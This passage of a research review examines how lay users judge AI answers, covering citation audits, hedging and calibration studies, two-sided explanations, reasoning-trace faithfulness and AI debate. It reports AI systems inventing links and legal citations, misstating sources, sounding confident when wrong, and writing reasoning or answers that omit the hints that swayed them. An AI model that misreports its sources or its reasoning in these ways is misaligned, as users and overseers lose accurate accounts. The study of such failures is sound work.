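Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. In another, it wrote that skin contains more water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. ChatGPT made these mistakes while defending false answers, and the researchers had not planted them.

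People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. So some people noticed the contradictions, as some had noticed faulty logic in Danry and colleagues' study of headlines. Even a reader who knows nothing about South America can see that 213 million is about half of 430 million.

Seventy percent of people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. With no explanation, they accepted about 73% of wrong answers. The contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect but done little else.

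The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in ways other than consistency. Kim and colleagues also point out that these contradictions were easy to spot, because the replies were short and needed no special knowledge. In a long answer about drug interactions or tenancy law, a lay user might not recognise that two statements conflict.

A consistent explanation is also only limited evidence that an answer is right. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was strong evidence of an error. But nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were consistent too. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and contradicts itself in a quarter of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, 150 are wrong but consistent, and 50 are wrong and contradict themselves. A consistent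 answer then has an 800 in 950 chance of being right, or about 84%, which is four percentage points higher than before the user checked.

A user can also look for contradictions between replies. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One wanted to know whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, checked the separate facts over three more rounds, and got the right answer.

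That was not typical. When the researchers had people revisit their questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for sources or telling it that it was wrong, the participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Links that are dead, invented or off the point

All of this applies to links that work and lead somewhere useful. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions a user might ask about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's own situation. A list of links alone usually indicates only that the sources exist, and sometimes it is wrong about that.

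In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether web addresses cited by ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had ever existed. If an address failed to load, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy from any date, they counted the address as invented.

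Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links did not work, and between 3% and 13% were apparently invented. The second range may be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. The system that produced the most links per query, a version of Gemini built for long research reports, also invented the largest share, so citing more sources did not make each one more reliable.

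Medicine did badly in a second test, which used experts' questions from 32 fields. In that test, 17.4% of the medical links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not work, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The audit covers only web addresses, not the invented court cases that have got lawyers into trouble.

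Dead links are at least easy to fix, so I see little excuse for an assistant that still cites pages that do not exist. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small program that tests each address before the user sees it, the share of broken links fell below 1% for each.

Checking that a page supports the claim is harder. SourceCheckup, an early and much-cited attempt to measure this in medicine, compares each statement in an answer with the sources cited for it. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, which describes the 2024 preprint, 30% of statements from a version of GPT-4 lacked support in their sources, even though it could look up documents before answering. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

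GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later audits of AI search tools found the same kind of problem. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined systems including GPT-5, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini and found that large fractions of their statements were unsupported by the sources they listed. On debated questions, the answers were also often one-sided and very confident.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports somewhat better results. When the researchers found evidence for a claim in the pages an assistant had retrieved, the assistant had usually cited a page containing it. But in a substantial fraction of cases the evidence was on a different cited page from the one attached to the claim, and sometimes it was on a page the assistant had retrieved but never cited. In those cases, a user who opened the attached link and found no evidence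 would be wrong to conclude that the claim was baseless.

An AI answer can also misreport the source it cites, which takes some attention to notice. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found an example while collecting answers from Google's AI search for an experiment. The answer recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26. It linked to a real article about adult vaccines, but the article gave a much wider age range. A 50-year-old who read only the answer might have decided that the advice did not apply to them.

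For the woman with the skipped heartbeats, the hardest of the three questions is whether the source applies to her case. A link could lead to a hospital's page on premature ventricular contractions, and the page could confirm that such beats are usually harmless in a healthy heart, but she still would not know whether her heart is healthy. Kim and colleagues' quiz questions did not have this problem, since Brazil's population is the same for everyone who asks. Links may therefore help less with medical and legal questions than they did in the quiz.

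### Whether bad links still reassure people

Li and Aral's experiment shows how people react when a link is bad. In early 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Some saw the answers with links, and others saw the same text without them. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a seven-point trust score.

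Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a statistically significant but tiny increase. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. It was not significant for the questions about vaccines and healthcare, so this is weak evidence that links increase trust in medical answers.

The better-known finding is that people trusted answers with a bad link about as much as answers with only good ones. For seven of the topics, Li and Aral prepared a second version with one link replaced by a broken or irrelevant one, and each person saw some answers in each version. The bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not significant. Even in the first answer people saw, when they were clicking and reading most, a bad link did not significantly lower trust.

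Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid or invented, but I think their result is slightly narrower. They spoiled only one link in each answer, so nobody rated an answer whose links were all bad. Given the margin of error, a bad link could also have cancelled up to about half of the small gain in trust. The experiment does show that a single bad link mostly goes unnoticed, as one would expect if few people open the links.

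The experiment also measured trust in the text, not whether people reached the right conclusion, so it doesn't conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that good links reduced overreliance. Links can reassure everyone a little and also help the minority who read them.

### Getting people to check

Kim and colleagues had asked participants not to do their own searches, but in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants use anything they liked. The 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. The chatbot always gave working links, a button next to it opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants visited.

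People still relied on the wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, particularly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer. Some people checked everything and others nothing. The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the pages people visited outside AI tools.

Consulting a second AI predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching did not. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which web pages conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so someone who searched would often have found the same mistake. Searching might well have helped on questions where the web is more reliable.

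Half the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which praised their questions and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other participants did.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, studied a similar effect with false health advice. They asked 477 people to help test what they said was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got misinformation back, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the advice more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd.

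The researchers also varied the help people had in checking the answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State's account of the study, describes four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The third had to click a button that checked whether evidence backed the answer, and the fourth could choose whether to click it. Nearly half of the fourth group did. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button; the warning icon alone did not lower it.

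Nearly half is a much higher rate than the 22–28% who opened links in the quiz. One reason may be that pressing a button that does the checking takes less effort than reading three web pages. But these participants also had only one answer to check, and they believed they were testing the system. In Li and Aral's experiment, people clicked most on the first of nine answers and less as they went on. People also checked more when Kim and colleagues sat with them and had them think aloud, opening sources 64% of the time, against 26% in the online experiment. The rate is probably well below half for someone alone at home, asking their tenth question of the week.

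Reminding people to check sources may not help. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, showed people AI search results with varying features and found that prompts to verify did not make them more likely to check. People were less likely to check when the sources looked highly credible. That may be a sensible way to save effort, but a respected hospital's name beside a claim could discourage readers from checking whether the hospital's page supports it.

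Liao and Sundar's experiment doesn't show whether their button improves judgement or only lowers trust, because every answer in it was false and any increase in suspicion counted as an improvement. If the button made people equally suspicious of correct advice, it would not help them tell correct advice from false, and it could put them off treatment they need. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with an assistant that is sometimes right.

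## Health questions: what happens when the AI says it is unsure

An assistant could spare lay users some checking by telling them which answers to doubt. Several of the quiz experiment's researchers had earlier tested this idea with medical questions. Their paper, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), one of the first large tests of the idea, found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. Later work suggests that such warnings help only if users can act on them and the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy.

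### Hedged answers to medical questions

The 404 participants, all in the United States, answered eight yes/no questions that most lay people would not know the answer to. They could look up anything they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, four right and four wrong.

One of these groups saw the answers written as plain statements. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The rest of the text was the same for everyone. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

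| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 | 72.8% |

(For people without AI, "accepted" means that they reached the same answer by themselves. The last column comes from a separate statistical model, so it differs slightly from what the others imply.)

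First-person hedges significantly raised accuracy. They also lowered overall agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%, and confidence in its answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but none were significant. The split between right and wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the overall result.

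Random hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A search can confirm a right answer or expose a wrong one, even if the hedge that prompted it was random.

First-person hedges may also have made people warier of the answers without hedges. People who saw first-person hedges accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group cited the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. More of the impersonal group blamed hard questions or conflicting sources, which would give them less reason to doubt the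 AI's other answers.

People without AI did best, but only because this AI was wrong half the time. If the AI were right 80% of the time, and people responded to its right answers and its wrong answers as they did in this study, those without AI would score about 75%, those who saw unhedged answers 77%, and those who saw first-person hedges 82%. Someone who copied every answer would score 80%.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them. Microsoft, where four of the five researchers worked, still includes such hedges in its design guidance, along with a warning that measures against overreliance can backfire.

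Small changes in how an AI expresses uncertainty can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". Yet people in the medical experiment ended up agreeing with more than 70% of the hedged answers. Some of them had checked first, but each hedged answer also came with a full explanation, which may have restored some trust.

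### What the model's confidence shows and what readers infer

A large language model gives each possible answer a probability, which users usually don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with readers' estimates of how likely each answer was to be right. Readers based their estimates only on the model's explanation.

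The comparison revealed two gaps. The calibration gap is how much worse readers' confidence matched the model's true accuracy than the model's own confidence did. For GPT-3.5, the model's confidence was off by an average of 10 percentage points and readers' confidence by 26, mostly because readers were too confident. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well readers' confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

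| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

These are old models, but the result shows that a model can contain useful information about its own reliability and still write explanations that don't convey it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes. People who rate answers during training may prefer detailed, confident ones, and a model that has already given an answer may then write whatever fits it.

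In a second set of experiments, the explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. With GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest stated only the answer and the model's confidence. Readers were more confident in longer explanations but no better at judging them, with a discrimination score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. This supports the suspicion from the headline study that length persuades people, although the longer texts also contained more reasons.

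The last column of the table shows the results when the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence. Readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and with GPT-3.5 their average calibration error fell from 26 points to 15. These results are simulated. Participants saw the three wordings regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match it. They also chose the cut-offs between the wordings to give good results on the same data, which inflates the figures. But with GPT-3.5, the average score across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.649, well above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

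Better judgement of the AI did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer, using only what they knew and what the AI had written. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI 39%. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy, because people who rightly doubted an answer had nothing better to replace it with. In the medical experiment, participants could search. A warning about the skipped heartbeats would likewise be most useful to someone who can see a doctor.

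### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

Several studies in 2026 found that the confidence an assistant states to users was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 problems in Indian contract law to the consumer versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI, and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of ten. Average confidence ranged from 8.8 to 9.4.

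| Assistant | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | Wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

All of Meta AI's mistakes came with near-maximum confidence. The instruction for the assistants to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict may have contributed, but a worried tenant might also demand a straight answer.

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law covered a given matter. The models could answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure. When asked to name an article, they were right at least 94% of the time for the EU's law but wrong most of the time for Saudi Arabia's. Across the whole test, their confidence averaged 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct responses. No confidence threshold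 would have removed most of the fabrications without also removing most of the correct answers.

Newer models also tend to pick an answer when none is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether six LLMs could identify what a cited court case had decided, with "none of these" among the options. When the correct option was missing, GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong one 67% of the time, Claude Haiku 5.5 81% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 38%. These are inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their probabilities distinguished questions with a correct option from those without one fairly well, scoring 0.73 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. So AI systems can give useful warnings, at least when the possible answers are listed in advance.

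The medical evidence comes mostly from small models. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that stated confidence could not usefully separate right from wrong answers to questions about medical images that took several steps of clinical reasoning. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tried different ways of asking models for their confidence, and none consistently improved calibration.

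*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six stronger models, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The models were doing one narrow task, judging the age of a writer, so the result is weak evidence about medicine. But the models also differed consistently in how confident they were overall, so "90% sure" may reflect which assistant the user asked more than whether the answer is right.

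In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest, so warnings are likely to be too weak where lay users most need them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models had more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's, which makes asking an assistant whether it is sure a weak check.

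### Why a calibrated "70%" still hides the errors

If developers fixed the overconfidence, an AI might mark all of its 1,000 answers "70% sure" and get 700 right. Users could not tell from the label which 300 were wrong.

A second AI also gets 700 right, but it marks 500 answers "95% sure" and 500 "45% sure". If it is also calibrated, the first group contains 475 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and the second contains 225 right and 275 wrong. The table compares what a user could do with each AI on yes/no questions, assuming a check always finds the right answer.

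| Stated confidence | Accept everything | Reject answers below 50% | Check half the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 70% correct | 70% correct | 85% correct |
| 95% on half, 45% on half | 70% correct | 75% correct | 97.5% correct |

With the first AI, the user has to check a random half of the answers and finds about 150 of the errors. With the second, they can check the doubtful half and find 275. The remaining 25 errors are among the answers marked "95% sure", which the user has no reason to check. If the user doesn't check any answers, even the second AI's excellent warnings add only five points.

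*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) concludes that low calibration error, meaning a small gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, does not show that the confidence is useful. In its tests on medical exam questions, two openly available models were strongly overconfident, and adjusting a single number that scales a model's confidence removed most of the calibration error. But letting the models skip the answers they were least certain of helped substantially only when the model was already accurate.

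A flat "70%" can still help someone decide whether to act. If the woman with the skipped beats learns there is a 30% chance the reassuring diagnosis is wrong, she has good reason to see a doctor. She doesn't need to know whether she is one of the 30%, because an unnecessary appointment is a small burden compared with a missed heart condition. This only works if the percentage matches how often the assistant is right, and current assistants' percentages often don't.

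A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" is even less useful. It appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't change the chance that any particular answer is right.

The random hedges in the medical experiment helped by prompting people to check, even though, like a notice shown with every reply, they carried no information about particular answers. Such a notice could in principle prompt checking too, but people soon stop noticing a line that is always there. The hedges stood out because they opened only half the replies. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon did not lower trust even in false health advice.

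### Percentages, scored steps and highlighted words

An assistant could instead show which parts of an answer are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who had degrees but no medical job. The participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four right. They could open its links or search the web.

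One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step. The last group saw the answer with its less certain words highlighted in red.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
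| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or people's ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. Highlighting significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about six points for both right and wrong answers, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. One problem is that the highlights showed how probable each word was when the model wrote it, and a word can be improbable either because the fact is doubtful or because the model could have used a synonym. People may also have assumed the unmarked words were reliable.

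Scoring each step made people check less. They opened a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without outside help, but they did so no better than people who saw no scores. A single score did not significantly reduce checking, but it did make people less confident in their own answers.

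The quality of the scores may explain the poor results. GPT-4o mini generated the scores itself. The researchers calibrated the step scores but chose not to select answers whose scores were good, because they wanted the scores to be realistic and models are often overconfident even when wrong. In the simulation with matched wording, by contrast, the cues came from internal probabilities that tracked accuracy, and readers benefited. But in the mole study, seeing the classifier's confidence did not stop people from following its wrong predictions.

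### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

Showing people an answer can also stop them from admitting that they are unsure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

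In the first experiment, people asked the AI questions live. In the next three, they could ask to see one of its earlier answers, and in the last, that answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
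|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer. They also gave fewer correct answers in total, so some people must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

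Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without payment, people's average confidence in their answers was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, although those with AI got just 10% right. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Payment made people consult the AI less when they had the choice, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. Payment also made people with AI somewhat more willing to decline in the last two experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this. Ten cents is a small incentive, and someone worried about their heart might take more care.

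The researchers picked questions to make this AI fail, so the fall in accuracy doesn't estimate how assistants affect people in general. Stronger models got most of the same questions right at least some of the time. People's reluctance to decline could have been sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had little reason to expect an AI to fail on nearly every question, and following a source that is usually right can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

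The confidence figures are more troubling, because people were about 76% sure of answers that were right a tenth of the time. The experiments did not compare this AI with one that said when it did not know. First-person hedges reduced overreliance in the medical experiment, so an "I don't know" from the AI might have led more people to say they didn't know either.

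## Exam problems: arguments for the answer and against it

An assistant whose stated confidence is unreliable could instead give users arguments for and against its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this format on exam problems that most participants could follow but not solve. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but people who read the AI's raw reasoning judged just as many answers correctly overall.

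### How the experiment worked

The physics, chemistry and mathematics problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, who would know enough to read an explanation but seldom enough to check the answer. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long working before it answers. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

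The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw R1's full working, called its reasoning trace. A third saw a short summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons for and against the answer.

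A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered. Each side could be up to 250 words, so the two-sided explanations could be twice as long as the one-sided ones.

### Which answers people accepted

Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and how many right answers it accepted. Because half the answers were right, those two figures also give the share of wrong answers accepted:

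acceptance of wrong answers = 1 − (2 × accuracy − acceptance of right answers)

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 1 − (2 × 0.538 − 0.609), or about 53%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 | 56.2% |
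| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

(The paper also prints acceptance of wrong answers directly, in figures that differ from these by about a point at most.)

People who saw the two-sided explanations accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. The two-sided explanations therefore did not simply make people more suspicious.

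### Whether reasoning traces only persuade

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for traces. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by two, so people told the two apart as well as they did with the two-sided format. The description fits one-sided explanations better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by five points, though they also raised acceptance of right ones by 14.

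The paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, compared with 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge. That is plausible, but it means that traces helped people with limited knowledge.

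All these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly 13 or 14 points either way. The true margin is wider because each person made several of the judgements. People accepted wrong answers six points less often with the two-sided format, and were about seven points more accurate with either that format or traces, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

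The participants most like lay users are those who said they could not solve a problem. They judged 58.9% of answers correctly with traces, 57.0% with summaries, 56.7% with two-sided explanations, 51.2% with one-sided explanations and 46.7% with the answer alone. Two-sided explanations did best only among people who thought they might solve the problem given more time. These subgroups are even smaller, but their results don't support choosing two-sided explanations over traces for people who said they could not solve the problem.

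Traces may help because they can show hesitation, one of the signs of failure that Lange finds missing in AI. One R1 trace that Palod and colleagues reproduce breaks off a calculation with a doubt about whether a rule always holds, then derives the rule again. A short summary would probably leave that doubt out. If such doubts are more common when the answer is wrong, a reader could notice this warning sign without following the mathematics.

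Participants' ratings of the traces offer slight evidence of this. About 56% of the traces they found unhelpful led to wrong answers, compared with 45% of those they found helpful (calculated from the paper's figures). When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that one has understood the AI's reasoning is therefore a poor reason to accept its answer.

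### Why the displayed reasoning may not be how the AI reached its answer

In 83% of cases, participants said that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations from the question and the answer, without seeing R1's working, so they could be faithful to that working only by chance, like the texts in the mole study.

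A trace can leave out what influenced an answer, even though the same model produced both. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes such a test on 12 freely available reasoning models. Their traces acknowledged the hints 87.5% of the time, but the answers written for the user did so only 28.6% of the time. The researchers measured this by counting keywords, a crude method. An earlier study by Anthropic found that even the traces mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

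How often a model acknowledges a hint varies with the hint as well as the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1, the model in the exam experiment, on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Even a step that appears in the trace may not have affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models restart their reasoning from each step 50 times and counted how often they ended with the same answer. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model decided to check its work had no effect. A later step that read much the same raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%, because it uncovered a sign error. Other AI models could only partly identify the important steps from the text, so a lay reader is unlikely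 to manage it.

In 61% of one small model's responses, most restarts from every step, including the first, reached the right answer. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But the model also wrote out reasoning in the restarts, so the result shows only that the particular steps in the original response were not essential.

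Reasoning that misrepresents how the AI reached its answer can still help users if it reads differently when the answer is wrong. Two-sided explanations avoid the problem of unfaithfulness because they give readers arguments to weigh and aren't presented as an account of how the AI reached its answer.

### How opposing arguments can help someone who can judge neither side

Goldman points out that a layperson can judge experts by how they answer each other, which suggests why including an argument against the answer might help. Someone arguing against a claim has a reason to look for its weakest point and show it to the reader. The reader then has to judge one dispute instead of a whole field, and can sometimes do so without expertise.

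In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to argue against a true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued that the claim was false because Neptune had 14 known moons. A reader who knows no astronomy can spot the error, since 14 is more than 13.

The arguments against a correct answer may also be visibly weak. Palod and colleagues reproduce the two-sided explanation for R1's correct answer to a calculus problem. The reasons against the answer are mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve a result, but R1 made none of them. A careful reader might notice that the explanation cites no actual error.

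Si and colleagues tested whether people could use such cues. They gave 80 people claims that others had written, based on Wikipedia, to be hard to verify. Sixteen people saw one-sided ChatGPT explanations, which reached the right verdict 78% of the time, and another 16 saw arguments for and against each claim.

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who read it judged 35% of claims correctly, while people who saw both sides judged 56% of the same claims correctly. When it was right, one-sided readers scored 87% and two-sided readers 73%. Weighting these figures by how often the one-sided explanation was right gives two-sided readers an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues report for one-sided readers.

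Part of that loss may have arisen because the two-sided readers saw the arguments but not ChatGPT's own verdict, so they could not simply follow a source that was right 78% of the time. In the exam experiment, people saw the AI's answer along with the arguments. An assistant that adds a case against its answer should therefore still make clear which answer it favours.

Original evidence may help readers as much as a second argument does. Si and colleagues gave another group Wikipedia passages, and this group was about as accurate as readers who saw arguments for both sides. They took about two and a half minutes per claim, though, compared with one minute for people who read a one-sided explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check AI answers about science news articles. Those given an AI explanation missed more errors than those given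 relevant passages from the article. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 non-experts an AI's verdict, with the evidence one click away. Most named the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether or not they also saw an explanation.

### Debates judged by non-experts

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge picks a winner. Unlike the sides in a two-sided explanation, the debaters can respond to each other. Researchers developed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and lay users are in the same position.

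In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and participants could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. In other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer chosen at random, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

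When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the people who had started with the right answer still had it at the end. People's confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

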